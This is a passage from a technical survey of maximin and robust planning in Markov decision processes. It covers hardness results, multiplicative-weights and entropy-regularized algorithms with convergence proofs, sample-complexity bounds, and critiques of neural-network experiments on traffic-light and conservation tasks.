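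The maximin problem over the same polytope is trivial. Choosing at random guarantees 0, and no policy guarantees more, since all rewards might be 0. For a fixed policy, the adversary minimizes a linear function of the rewards in the maximin problem but maximizes a convex one in the regret problem.

### What is tractable when transitions are uncertain

Finding a worst-case-optimal policy is hard in general when the uncertain transition probabilities are coupled, even if there are only a few possible models. According to Grand-Clément, it is NP-hard to find the history-dependent policy with the best worst case over just two given transition models. If the uncertainty is instead between two reward functions, a linear program can solve the problem.

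Grand-Clément shows that the problem can be hard even for sets in which a few shared factors drive all the transitions, which researchers had claimed were tractable. The difficulty depends on the rewards. In the simplest such model, the next state has the same unknown distribution p whatever the agent does. If the reward depends on both the current and the next state, the chance of each pair of consecutive states is a product of two entries of p, and the Clique argument applies again. (The preprint credits ChatGPT with this proof too.) In this hard case, the transitions lie in a convex polytope and the rewards are known. The model is easy only if rewards don't depend on the next state, since it is then equivalent to a rectangular one.

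Kumar and colleagues study all transition probabilities within a total distance β of a nominal table, measured by an L_p norm such as the Euclidean norm. The general hardness proof does not carry over to this case because it needs many linear constraints to encode an integer program, and a norm ball imposes only one constraint on the distance. For p = 1 the encoding still works, but the resulting integer program has a single simple constraint and is easy to solve.

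They also simplify the adversary's problem. The ball is a union of infinitely many rectangular sets, one for each way b of dividing the distance among the state-action pairs. Within each of these sets, the worst case shifts probability in the same direction k from every state, towards next states with lower value. This gives the worst-case return as

$$J-\gamma\,\max_{b,\,k}\ \frac{\langle k,v\rangle\,\langle d,b\rangle}{1+\gamma\,\langle k,v_b\rangle}$$

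Here J, v and d are the policy's return, state values and discounted state visits under the nominal probabilities, b is averaged over the policy's actions, and v_b is the policy's value function if b were the reward. Angle brackets denote sums of products over states. One can therefore compute the penalty without solving a new MDP for each candidate set of transitions.

Maximizing this fraction over b and k together is not a convex problem. Kumar and colleagues call the case only "potentially tractable", and although one hardness proof fails here, another might succeed. They also assume that β is small enough for every table in the set to contain valid probabilities, which excludes nominal probabilities of 0 unless the adversary cannot change them.

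Gradient methods improve a policy in small steps. Kumar and colleagues cite a proof that such a method comes within ε of the maximin value after a number of steps that grows as 1/ε⁴, even for non-rectangular sets. But each step requires finding the worst-case transition probabilities for the current policy, which is the NP-hard evaluation problem. With uncertain rewards, the same step only requires minimizing a linear function.

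### Worst cases and typical instances

The table lists the main results. "Evaluation" means finding the worst case of one given policy, so a hardness result in that row applies even without optimizing the policy.

| What is uncertain | Set | Policies | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Any set over which linear functions are easy to minimize, coupled or not | Randomized | Polynomial |
| Rewards | One deviating terminal reward, two periods | Deterministic | Strongly NP-hard; a factor of about 1/5 is achievable |
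| Rewards | Any budget of deviations, many periods | Deterministic and memoryless | No constant factor unless P = NP |
| Rewards, with minimax regret | List of reward functions | Randomized | Polynomial |
| Rewards, with minimax regret | Polytope given by inequalities | Randomized | NP-hard |
| Transitions | Convex and rectangular by state | Randomized | Polynomial |
| Transitions | General convex set | Evaluation | Strongly NP-hard |
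| Transitions | Two given models | History-dependent | NP-hard |
| Transitions | L_p ball | Evaluation | Open |
| Transitions | Budget of deviations, fixed in advance | Randomized | NP-hard |
| Transitions | Budget of deviations, fixed in advance | Deterministic | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| Rewards and transitions | Budget of deviations, adaptive adversary | History-dependent | Polynomial |
| Rewards and transitions, with rewards that depend on the next state | Polytope, rectangular by state | Evaluation | NP-hard |

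An NP-hardness proof shows that some inputs are difficult, but those inputs may not resemble the ones that arise in practice. Wu and colleagues tested their two-period algorithm on 93 generated instances, and it achieved at least 91% of the optimal worst-case value on every one, far above the guaranteed 20%. On machine-replacement problems adapted from earlier work, it was optimal or within 0.1% of optimal.

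The partition instances are less informative than the percentages suggest. With 15 boxes, the best possible worst case is 14/15, and a careless policy that puts twice the fair share into one box still earns 13/15, or 93% of the optimum. High scores on large instances are therefore almost automatic, and the scores do rise with size.

Some instances are also hard to solve in practice. A commercial integer-programming solver reached its 900-second limit on 6 of 8 instances designed to be hard, each with 45 intermediate states, while the approximation algorithm took less than 15 seconds on every instance in that family. Where the solver timed out, the "optimum" used for comparison may not be proven optimal.

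Hardness of approximation can also depend on extreme differences in the size of rewards. In the street-map proof, with ten destinations and ε = 0.01, the largest reward is 10¹⁸ times the smallest. The proof does not cover problems whose rewards all lie within a factor of a hundred of one another, and those may have much better approximations.

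## Iterative algorithms and their convergence proofs

The linear program for uncertain rewards needs a full table of transition probabilities and can take hours on large problems. Iterative algorithms need only a way to solve ordinary MDPs, exactly or approximately, so they also work with reinforcement learning, which learns good policies from experience. They treat the maximin problem as a game in which two players adjust to each other over many rounds.

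### The game between the agent and the adversary

The agent chooses a policy π. The adversary chooses weights w₁, …, w_K on the reward functions, none negative and adding up to 1. The agent receives, and the adversary pays,

$$G(\pi,w)=\sum_i w_i\,R(\pi,r_i)$$

Against a fixed policy, the adversary does best by putting all the weight on the reward function with the lowest return, so the agent faces the maximin problem. The Nash equilibria of this game, where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice, are the pairs of a maximin policy and least-favourable weights.

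The adversary chooses the weights w to minimize L(w), the best return any policy can earn under the weighted average of the reward functions. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that L is convex and piecewise linear. In the stay-or-go example, the graph of L is a V with its lowest point at a weight of 9/14 on r1, where the best policy switches from going at once to staying for ever.

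### Multiplicative weights

The basic algorithm runs for T rounds. Let B be the length of an interval that contains every possible return, and let η be a step size.

1. Start with equal weights on the K reward functions.
2. Solve the ordinary MDP for the current averaged reward function, and compute the return vector of the resulting policy.
3. Multiply each weight wᵢ by exp(−η × return under rᵢ / B), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. Reward functions that did badly gain weight relative to the others.
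4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. At the end, average the occupancy measures of all T policies and recover a stationary policy from the average.

The proof that this works takes a few lines. Let ℓ(t,i) be the return under rᵢ in round t, shifted and divided by B so that it lies between 0 and 1. Before round t, the weight of rᵢ is proportional to exp(−η × the sum of its earlier ℓ's). Let W_t be the sum of these exponentials over all i, so that W₁ = K. One round changes it by the factor

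$$\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t}=\sum_i w_{t,i}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell(t,i)}\ \le\ \exp\Big(-\eta\sum_i w_{t,i}\,\ell(t,i)+\frac{\eta^2}{8}\Big)$$

where the inequality is Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound for averages of exponentials. After T rounds, W is at least as large as any single one of its terms. Multiplying the factors together and taking logarithms gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t,i} w_{t,i}\,\ell(t,i)\ \le\ \min_i\ \frac1T\sum_t \ell(t,i)\;+\;\frac{\ln K}{\eta T}+\frac{\eta}{8}$$

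With η = √(8 ln K / T), the last two terms add up to √(ln K / 2T). Now undo the rescaling. The left side becomes the average of G(π_t, w_t), and each of these is at least the maximin value v*, because π_t is a best response to w_t. The minimum on the right becomes the worst-case return of the averaged policy $\bar\pi$. Therefore

$$\min_i R(\bar\pi,r_i)\ \ge\ v^*-B\sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{2T}}$$

Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most ε takes B² ln K / (2ε²) rounds. Increasing the number of reward functions K from 2 to 1,000 multiplies the number of rounds by only ten, but halving ε multiplies it by four. In the stay-or-go example, where B = 18, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 takes about 11,000 rounds.

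*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same scheme for Tchebycheff scalarization, a version of minimax regret that multiplies each shortfall by a chosen preference weight. The planning error has the same form, √(H² log K / T) for episodes of H steps. The algorithm outputs either the averaged occupancy measure or one of the T policies drawn at random.

### Stay or go, round by round

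With a large fixed step, η = 0.9, each round multiplies the weight on a reward function by exp(−0.05 × return), using the return under that function. The weights start equal, so going is worth 9 and staying 5. The agent goes and earns 0 under r1 and 18 under r2, which raises the weight on r1 to 0.71. Staying is now worth 7.11 and going 5.20, so the agent stays and earns 10 under r1 and 0 under r2. The weight on r1 falls to 0.60, and the agent goes again. From round 2 on, the agent's choices repeat every 14 rounds, with nine rounds of staying and five of going.

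| Round | Policy in that round | Its worst case | Average return vector so far | Worst case of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go at once | 0 | (0, 18) | 0 |
| 2 | Always stay | 0 | (5, 9) | 5 |
| 10 | Always stay | 0 | (6, 7.2) | 6 |
| 100 | Always stay | 0 | (6.40, 6.48) | 6.40 |
| 1,000 | Go at once | 0 | (6.42, 6.44) | 6.42 |

The average approaches (45/7, 45/7), but every policy in the sequence has a worst case of 0. The sequence therefore has average-iterate convergence, in which the mean of the first T policies approaches a solution, but not last-iterate convergence, in which the T-th policy does. A smaller step would make the weights settle near 9/14, but the policy would keep jumping, since each best response is one of the two deterministic policies.

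The bound is very pessimistic here. After 1,000 rounds, it allows a shortfall of 2.04 for this step size and 0.34 for the best step size, but the actual shortfall is 0.009. The ratio of the two weights stays within fixed limits, and its logarithm is 0.05 times the difference between the total returns, so the gap between the two average returns shrinks at a rate of 1/T.

The algorithm can also use the upper and lower bounds that certify a policy to decide when to stop. After ten rounds, the lowest G(π_t, w_t) is 6.68 and the worst case of the average is 6.00, so the maximin value lies between them.

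Two shortcuts fail. Averaging action probabilities instead of occupancy measures gives a worst case of only 1.52 after 1,000 rounds. The other shortcut is for the adversary to put all its weight on whichever reward function gave the lowest return in the previous round, ignoring earlier rounds. The agent then alternates between staying and going, and the average remains at (5, 9).

Averaging occupancy measures requires storing them in a table. An agent whose policies are neural networks can store every policy and draw one at random, but averaging the networks' parameters does not average their occupancy measures. This is the main reason to want the last iterate to converge.

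### Why regularization stops the cycling

A game in which each player picks one number shows the mechanism. One player picks x to minimize xy and the other picks y to maximize it, so the equilibrium is (0, 0). If both take gradient steps of size η, then x becomes x − ηy and y becomes y + ηx. The squared distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of 1 + η² every round, so (x, y) spirals outwards. If each player also has a penalty of τ/2 times the square of its own number, the factor becomes (1 − ητ)² + η². This is below 1 for small enough steps, so (x, y) spirals in to the equilibrium.

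Entropy plays the role of the penalty in the maximin problem. The agent maximizes

$$\min_i R(\pi,r_i)+\tau\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[-\sum_t\gamma^t\ln\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

where the second term is the policy's discounted entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, and τ sets its importance. This makes the solution unique. The entropy term is concave in the occupancy measure, and averaging two tables raises it strictly unless both have the same action proportions in every state. Two tables with the same proportions come from the same policy and so are identical. If two different tables were optimal, their average would thus be better than either.

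Entropy also smooths the corner in L(w), so that a small change in the weights causes a small change in the best response. A 2024 example from Park and colleagues has one state and three actions with reward vectors (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The least-favourable weights are equal, and an ordinary solver given those weights picks the first or second action, whose worst-case reward is 0. With entropy, each of these actions has probability 1/(2 + e^(−1/(2τ))), which is 0.498 at τ = 0.1.

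### How much bias the entropy adds

The regularized solution approximates a maximin policy. Park, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, prove that the optimal values of the two problems differ by at most τ ln|A| / (1 − γ). In the three-action example with τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 1.10, but the regularized policy's worst-case value is only 0.017 below the optimum of 15.

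In the stay-or-go example, the policy has no bias for any τ below about 4.16. At 45/7 discounted stays, reducing the number of stays raises the entropy term by 0.24τ per stay but lowers the worst-case return by 1 per stay. The entropy term changes the adversary's weights instead. At τ = 1, the weight on r1 is 0.73 rather than 9/14, and the policy still stays with probability 18/19.

Some algorithms also regularize the adversary, which then minimizes G minus τ_w times the entropy of its weights. The agent in effect maximizes

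$$-\tau_w\ln\sum_i e^{-R(\pi,r_i)/\tau_w}$$

which is the smooth substitute for the minimum that rises with every return. It lies below the true minimum by at most τ_w ln K. If the adversary alone is regularized in the stay-or-go example, the worst-case return falls from 6.43 by 0.21 for each unit of τ_w.

Game theorists have proved similar results for zero-sum games in general. In matrix games, where each player makes a single choice, *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (2021) shows that the last iterate converges at a geometric rate. For the regularized game in *The Harder Path* (2026), which also has a unique equilibrium, exploitability, the amount that the players could gain by best responding to each other in the original game, is at most proportional to τ. With a fixed coefficient, exploitability usually stays above zero, as *NashDreamer*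 (2026) notes for magnetic mirror descent. The coefficient can instead be shrunk during training, but that paper reports no known convergence proof for doing so.

*Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) extends the geometric rate to games with many states and reaches an ε-equilibrium of the original game with a coefficient proportional to (1 − γ)ε. But the opponent in a Markov game chooses separately in each state, so applying the method to reward uncertainty solves the problem for the rectangular hull of the uncertainty set, not for an adversary who must commit to a single reward function.

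*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) shows that the exploitability of the last iterate cannot fall faster than t^(−1/4) when players do not coordinate and see only the payoffs of the choices they made. The paper also gives a method that attains this rate. A maximin planner is in a better position because one program runs both players and can compute the whole return vector.

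### Updating the weights by gradient steps

The smoothed L(w) has a convenient derivative. Park and colleagues show in their 2026 paper that its gradient with respect to the weights is the return vector of the current regularized policy, without the entropy. Their algorithm solves the regularized MDP for the current weights, moves the weights a small step against the return vector, and projects them back so that they are non-negative and add up to 1. The gradient of L changes at most at the rate

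$$\alpha=\frac{1}{\tau(1-\gamma)}\sum_i\Big(\frac{r_i^{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Big)^2$$

and the step size is 1/α. In the stay-or-go example, α is 5,000/τ, so the step is τ/5,000. Halving τ halves the bound on the bias but also halves the step.

Park and colleagues prove that the distance from the optimal weights shrinks by a constant factor each round, up to an error from solving the MDPs inexactly. The proof assumes that in some visited state the actions' value vectors, measured from their average, span all K dimensions. In a state with |A| actions, these vectors span at most |A| − 1 dimensions, so the assumption requires more actions than reward functions. It fails in the stay-or-go example, although Park and colleagues describe it as failing only in degenerate settings. The algorithm still works there because only the difference between the two weights matters and L is strictly convex in that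 direction. Their paper also analyses the case without the assumption.

### Updating policy and weights together

Solving an MDP in every round is expensive. Primal-dual methods take one small step in the policy and one in the weights instead. Byeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, use these updates for policies stored as tables:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)\propto \pi_t(a\mid s)^{\,c}\,\exp\Big(\frac{1-c}{\tau}\,Q_t(s,a)\Big),\qquad w_{t+1,i}\propto w_{t,i}^{\,b}\,\exp\Big(-\frac{1-b}{\tau_w}\,R(\pi_t,r_i)\Big)$$

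Q_t(s,a) is the regularized value of taking action a in state s and following π_t afterwards, under the current weights. The exponents are c = 1 − ητ/(1 − γ) and b = 1/(1 + λτ_w), where η is the step size for the policy and λ is the step size for the weights. Exponents below 1 reduce the influence of old preferences, which damps the cycle. As τ_w goes to 0, b goes to 1 and the second formula becomes multiplicative weights.

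The policy has to change faster than the weights to stay close to a best response. Byeon and colleagues set η proportional to a small number ε and λ proportional to ε². They prove that the policy, the weights and the values then converge in the last iterate, and that each round multiplies the error by at most 1 − ε²/2.

The theorem has a condition that makes it much weaker than it looks. It requires

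$$\tau_w\ \ge\ \frac{12K\,(r_{\max}+\tau\ln|A|)^2}{\tau\,(1-\gamma)^4}$$

where r_max is the largest absolute reward. No τ makes the right side small, and its lowest possible value is 48 K r_max ln|A| / (1 − γ)⁴. In the stay-or-go example that is about 1.3 million, although no return exceeds 18. An adversary regularized this strongly keeps its two weights equal to within about a thousandth of a percent. The agent then converges to the policy that is best for the plain average plus entropy, and its worst case is at most 3.4 for any permitted τ, against a maximin value of 6.43.

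Byeon and colleagues also note that the bias is linear in τ and τ_w, so small coefficients give nearly the right answer, but the convergence theorem does not cover small coefficients. The evidence that they work is experimental. Exploitability in the original game fell quickly on 50 random tabular problems in each of three sizes, the largest with four states, four actions and four reward functions. On three random problems with two states, their method settled near the true optimum while the 2024 algorithm of Park and colleagues oscillated. Their method presumably ran with coefficients far below the theorem's threshold.

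The maximin problem is concave in occupancy measures but not in policy parameters. If p is the probability of staying, the return under r1 is p/(1 − 0.9p), which is convex in p. Its slope is 1 at p = 0, 46 at the maximin policy and 100 at p = 1, so a gradient step size that works near p = 0 is far too large near p = 1. The update above avoids this problem because it uses action values, which don't depend on how often the agent visits a state.

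If a tabular policy keeps visiting every state and no small change can improve its worst-case return, it is optimal, even though that return is not concave in the policy. This is because moving a short way in a straight line from any occupancy measure towards a better one raises the worst-case return immediately, and requires only a small change in action probabilities.

When transitions are uncertain, the bottleneck is the adversary's step, which finds the worst transitions for a fixed policy. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2023) does this with a randomized search that reaches the global optimum but is inefficient. Its faster method is only approximate, with an error that grows as the uncertainty set becomes less rectangular.

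### When the agent must learn the transitions

If the transition probabilities are unknown, the cost that matters is the number of observed transitions. Let S and A be the numbers of states and actions, and let H stand for 1/(1 − γ) in discounted problems and for the length of an episode otherwise. Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models*, assumes a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. From a single dataset, the learner must produce an ε-optimal policy for every weighted average of K known reward functions. Wang proves that, up to logarithmic factors in the other quantities, the necessary and sufficient number of queries is

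$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\,\min\{S,\ \ln(eK)\}$$

The first factor is the amount of data needed for one reward function. If there are enough states, going from 4 reward functions to 1,000 multiplies the second factor by 3.3. Earlier bounds grew in proportion to K, the number of reward functions. The new bound grows more slowly because similar weights require similar data. The proof compares reward functions on successively finer grids instead of treating every point of the finest grid separately.

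*Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers an agent that learns from whole episodes and needs a good policy for each reward function on a list. Having these policies is not enough to find a maximin policy. In an example of Wang's, three actions have reward vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6). Mixing the policies that are best for each reward function guarantees at most 0.5, while the third action, which is best for neither, guarantees 0.6.

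| Source | What the learner obtains | Leading term |
|---|---|---|
| Wang | A near-optimal policy for every weighted average | SAH³ min{S, ln(eK)}/ε² queries |
| *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* | A near-optimal policy for each listed reward function | SAH³ ln K/ε² episodes |
| Qiu and colleagues | The smallest weighted shortfall, for one set of preferences | K S²AH⁴/ε² episodes |
| Qiu and colleagues, exploring first | The same for any number of preferences | S²AH⁶/ε² episodes |
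| Byeon and colleagues | The last iterate of the regularized game, to accuracy ε | K SAH³/(κ⁶ε²) queries, where κ sets the step sizes |

The rows cannot be used to rank the methods because queries and episodes are different units. The first two results also do not give a maximin policy. Multiplicative weights could use Wang's learner to choose the policy in each round, but the adversary would also need accurate estimates of that policy's K returns.

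In the last row, κ is the small number that sets the step sizes. The factor 1/κ⁶, which is a million at κ = 0.1, arises because the algorithm must estimate all values again in each round, accurately enough for the proof to hold.

### Function approximation and neural networks

Multiplicative weights tolerates errors well. Suppose that each round's policy earns within ε of the best available policy for the current weights, and that every estimated return is within δ of the truth. Repeating the proof with these errors gives, for a random draw from the T policies,

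$$\text{worst case}\ \ge\ v_\Pi-\varepsilon-2\delta-B\sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{2T}}$$

where v_Π is the best worst case of any random mixture of policies that the model can represent. This holds for any kind of model, including a neural network. The difficulty lies in showing that ε is small.

Guarantees for learned policies usually rest on two assumptions. The first is that the model can represent the relevant value functions almost exactly. Any remaining error is included in ε, often multiplied by powers of 1/(1 − γ). The second is coverage, meaning that the training data include the states a better policy would visit. The game makes coverage harder. In the stay-or-go example, an agent that has just learned to stay for ever collects no data from g, even though its best response in a later round is to spend all its time there. It therefore has to keep old data or explore deliberately.

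Few results of this kind exist for the problem itself. Wang reports that Hu and Yu proved near-optimal bounds for linear MDPs, in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features, but those bounds apply to weighted sums rather than the minimum. Qiu and colleagues leave function approximation to future work, and the theorems of Byeon and colleagues cover only the tabular case.

Max-min and min-max can differ when a coarse model replaces a tabular policy. Suppose an agent chooses left or right at two successive junctions, and r1 gives a reward of 1 for going left twice while r2 gives 1 for going right twice. A tabular policy can choose with equal probability at the first junction and repeat that choice at the second, because the second junction is a different state after each choice. This guarantees an expected return of 1/2. Now suppose the model is so coarse that it goes left with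 the same probability p everywhere. Its expected returns are p² and (1 − p)², so its max-min value is 1/4. But for any weights on r1 and r2, either "always left" or "always right" has a weighted average return of at least 1/2, so the min-max value is at least 1/2. No last iterate can therefore guarantee 1/2, but choosing with equal probability between stored "always left" and "always right" models does.

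Milosevic and Scherf note that the map from a network's parameters to its occupancy measure is highly non-convex, so results from convex optimization need not carry over. But they are optimistic about actor-critic methods, which improve a policy network in small steps guided by a learned estimate of values. These methods already make only local improvements when there is one reward function, and a nonlinear objective makes that no worse if it is differentiable in the occupancy measure. The minimum return is not differentiable where two returns are equal, which is often the case at the maximin policy. Regularizing the adversary's weights solves this problem by replacing the minimum with a smooth minimum, which is differentiable everywhere.

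## Experiments with neural-network policies in simulated tasks

Few theorems cover maximin planning with neural networks, so researchers have tested such policies mainly in simulators. The agent in these tests usually is not given the transition probabilities and must learn from sampled steps.

### Learning the weights and the policy together

In 2024, Park and colleagues published a method that searches for the least-favourable weights while it trains a policy for the current weights. For fixed weights w and an entropy coefficient τ, the value of each state satisfies

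$$v(s)=\tau\ln\sum_a\exp\Big(\frac1\tau\Big[\sum_i w_i r_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big]\Big)$$

This is the ordinary Bellman equation with a smooth maximum over the actions. A neural network learns from recorded steps to predict the quantity in square brackets, Q(s,a), and the agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ).

To improve the weights, the algorithm needs the slope of L(w), the best value available under the weights w. Park and colleagues had no formula for the slope, so they estimated it at each step of training:

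1. Make 20 small random changes to the current weights.
2. Copy the Q-network 20 times, and train each copy for one step with its own changed weights, using the same 32 recorded steps for all of them.
3. Read the value of the start state from each copy.
4. Fit a straight-line relationship between the weights and these values by linear regression.
5. Move the weights a little way against the slope of the line, and project them back so that they are non-negative and add up to 1.

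With enough random changes, the regression provably recovers the slope of a slightly smoothed version of L. The proof assumes exact values of L at the changed weights, which one training step does not give. All 20 copies estimate the next state's value with the same stored network, so their targets differ only in the immediate rewards of the 32 recorded steps. The estimated slope therefore reflects short-term rewards more than returns. It can still have the right direction if the reward function with the lowest immediate rewards also has the lowest return.

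Park and colleagues (2026) list inexact gradient estimates as a weakness of the 2024 method. Their formula gives the slope as the current policy's return vector, which makes the 20 copies unnecessary.

### Mazes, traffic lights and sea otters

Park and colleagues compared their 2024 method with two baselines. The first uses deep Q-learning, a standard method, to train a network to predict the value of each action under the plain average of the rewards. The second, Min-DQN, predicts a separate value for each reward function and takes the action whose lowest value is highest. It targets the expected minimum within an episode rather than the maximin criterion. Optimizing that expected minimum requires accounting for the rewards the agent has already collected, which Min-DQN ignores, so it is a weak baseline under either criterion.

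| Task and measure | Learned weights | Average reward | Min-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze: items of type 1 (at most 1) | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Maze: items of type 2 (at most 3) | 2.88 | 2.56 | 0.60 |
| Traffic: lowest return | −1,455 | −2,397 | −1,837 |
| Conservation: returns for the two species | 27 and 38 | 4 and 87 | 22 and 29 |

In the maze, one policy can collect all four items, so the two reward functions do not conflict. An agent that maximizes the average should learn the same policy as a maximin agent. The test therefore measures how well each method learns more than how it trades off returns. Min-DQN learned slowly because its values start near zero, and the lowest one stays there until the agent happens to collect both types of item.

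In the traffic task, which is a better test, an agent controls the lights at a simulated junction where four times as many cars arrive from the north and south as from the east and west. It chooses one of four light phases every 30 seconds, and each road has its own reward function, which penalizes waiting time. Training lasted 100,000 decisions, or about 333 episodes. The method learned weights of 0.43 for north, 0.30 for south, 0.15 for east and 0.12 for west. The standard deviation of the four returns was 175, compared with 937 for the agent trained on the average reward. When Park and colleagues kept the weights equal throughout training, the gap between the busy and quiet roads widened again.

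At an exact solution, all reward functions with positive weights have equal returns, even with the entropy term. The remaining spread of 175 therefore suggests that the policy or the weights had not converged.

In the conservation task, an agent manages endangered sea otters and their prey, and each population has its own reward function. Compared with maximizing the average reward, learning the maximin weights on the two rewards raised the lower return from 4 to 27 but reduced the other from 87 to 38.

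Learning the weights increased training time by a factor of about 1.1 in the traffic task (65.4 seconds per episode instead of 60.3) and 5.1 in the conservation task.

All three tests used small networks and five random seeds, and the tables give no spread between seeds. Park and colleagues also average each return over the seeds before taking the minimum. The resulting score is that of drawing one of the five trained networks at random, and it can be high even when individual networks fail. Suppose that in the stay-or-go example three seeds learn to stay for ever and two learn to go at once. The averaged return vector is (6, 7.2), which gives a score of 6, although each network has a worst case of 0.

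### Methods that followed in 2025 and 2026

Byeon and colleagues replaced the 20 copies with their closed-form update, which needs only the K returns of the current policy. If those returns stayed fixed at R₁, …, R_K, repeated updates would bring the weights to

$$w_i\ \propto\ e^{-R_i/\tau_w}$$

where τ_w is the adversary's entropy coefficient. The right coefficient depends on the size of the returns. For the weights to settle at 0.43 for north and 0.12 for west, as in the 2024 traffic test, north's return has to stay 1.28τ_w below west's. At τ_w = 100 that is a lasting gap of 128 units. At τ_w = 1 the gap is negligible, but an error of 10 units in one estimated return would change the ratio of the weights by a factor of about 22,000.

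Byeon and colleagues also modify the algorithm with adaptive regularization, a natural response to this problem. They call the two versions ERAM and ARAM and report that their neural-network implementation beats earlier baselines in many environments, including traffic-signal control. The 2024 scores are therefore best treated as a baseline that later methods reportedly beat.

The 2026 method of Park and colleagues adds constraints. It maximizes the lowest of K returns while keeping L other returns above thresholds that the designer sets. Each constraint has a multiplier u, and the agent trains on the reward

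$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,r_i(s,a)+\sum_{l=1}^{L}u_l\,c_l(s,a)$$

where c_l is the reward function of constraint l. The weights w always add up to 1, but a multiplier can keep growing for as long as the policy violates its constraint, and it falls towards 0 when there is slack.

Combining maximin with constraints avoids some of the trouble that maximin has with units. A designer can include the waiting times on several roads in the minimum, because they share a unit, and treat greenhouse-gas emissions as a constraint. The algorithm then never compares seconds of waiting with grams of gas, though somebody still has to choose the emissions limit. Park and colleagues tested the method on heating and cooling in a simulated building, on walking robots and on traffic with an emissions limit. They report that it balanced the lowest return against the constraints better than the baselines did.

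### Reward functions within a distance of a nominal one

With a finite list of reward functions, an algorithm has to learn the adversary's weights. Gadot and colleagues study coupled sets, which contain every reward function within an L_p distance α of a nominal function r₀. For these sets, a formula gives the adversary's best choice.

Let μ be the occupancy measure of a policy, and let the adversary add a deviation δ to r₀. The return changes by the sum of μ(s,a)δ(s,a). By Hölder's inequality, this sum is at least −‖δ‖_p‖μ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The adversary reaches that bound with the deviation

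$$\delta(s,a)=-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(s,a)}{\|\mu\|_q}\right)^{q-1}$$

which has a norm of exactly α. The worst-case return is therefore

$$\min_r R(\pi,r)=R(\pi,r_0)-\alpha\,\|\mu^{\pi}\|_q$$

The adversary lowers rewards most for the actions the agent uses most often, so the agent does better if it spreads out its visits. Gadot and colleagues call the resulting penalty frequency regularization.

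The effect of optimizing for the worst case depends heavily on the norm. For p = 1, the adversary applies the whole perturbation to the most frequent state-action pair, or splits it among pairs that tie. For p = ∞, it can lower every reward by α, which reduces every policy's return by α/(1 − γ), so the policy that is best for r₀ is also the maximin policy.

To see the effect of the Euclidean norm (p = 2), take the stay-or-go example with the average of r1 and r2 as the nominal function, so that staying pays 0.5 and each step in g pays 1. A policy with x discounted stays has a nominal return of 9 − 0.4x. With α = 1, three ways of planning give:

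| The agent plans for | Discounted stays | Worst case over the Euclidean ball |
|---|---|---|
| The nominal reward function only | 0 | −0.06 |
| The rectangular hull of the ball | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| The ball itself | 2.96 | 0.79 |

An agent that plans against the hull also computes the wrong value for its own policy. It calculates a worst case of −0.81, but no reward function in the ball gives the policy a value that low.

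Changing an action in one state changes how often the agent visits the others, and so changes the penalty everywhere. The agent therefore can't find the maximin policy here by choosing the best action in each state separately, so Gadot and colleagues use a policy gradient. In each round, they estimate the occupancy measure, compute the worst-case reward function from the formula, and improve the policy a little under that function. They can ignore the adversary's reaction to the change, because a small shift away from the adversary's best choice has no first-order effect on the return. For policies stored as tables and 1 < p < ∞, they prove that the gap to the maximin value shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of rounds.

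### Coupled and rectangular sets in practice

Gadot and colleagues compared this method with planning for a rectangular set on random problems with 5, 10 or 15 states and five actions. The rectangular set allowed a deviation of α in each state separately. They tested each policy on 1,000 reward functions drawn from a Gaussian distribution centred on r₀, with correlated errors, and averaged the worst 5% of the returns. The policies planned for the coupled set scored higher and depended less on α.

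The result fits the theory, but the evidence is limited. The appendix lists only one random seed. The two sets also differ in size at the same α, since with 15 states the rectangular set contains reward functions up to 3.9α from r₀. Neither set matches the test distribution, because Gaussian errors are unbounded.

For larger problems, Gadot and colleagues add their penalty to PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. This requires a second network, d, that estimates how often the policy visits each state. They train it with the rule

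$$d(s_t)\leftarrow d(s_t)+\eta\,\big[\mathbb{1}[t=0]+\gamma\,d(s_{t+1})-d(s_t)\big]$$

where the bracketed 1 counts only on the first step of an episode. The rule looks ahead to the next state, while the flow constraints for an occupancy measure add up arrivals from earlier states, and the two have different solutions. If the agent in the stay-or-go example goes at once, the true discounted visits are 1 for s and 9 for g. The printed rule gives 1 for s and 0 for g, so the state the agent visits most would get no penalty. If the code follows the printed rule, the experiments tested a different regularizer from the one in the theorem.

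Gadot and colleagues tested two tasks, each with 10 seeds. In Mountain Car, a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, and they added a penalty for actions below a certain size. In Ant, a four-legged robot walks forwards, and the added penalty applies within a band around the centre line. They trained with one width for the penalized range and tested with many. The comparison included plain PPO and domain randomization, which trains on many perturbed reward functions.

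Their method beat both when the range was far from its training value. It also beat plain PPO under the training reward function, which Gadot and colleagues consider unsurprising because regularization can also improve average performance. Some of the advantage may therefore have little to do with robustness.

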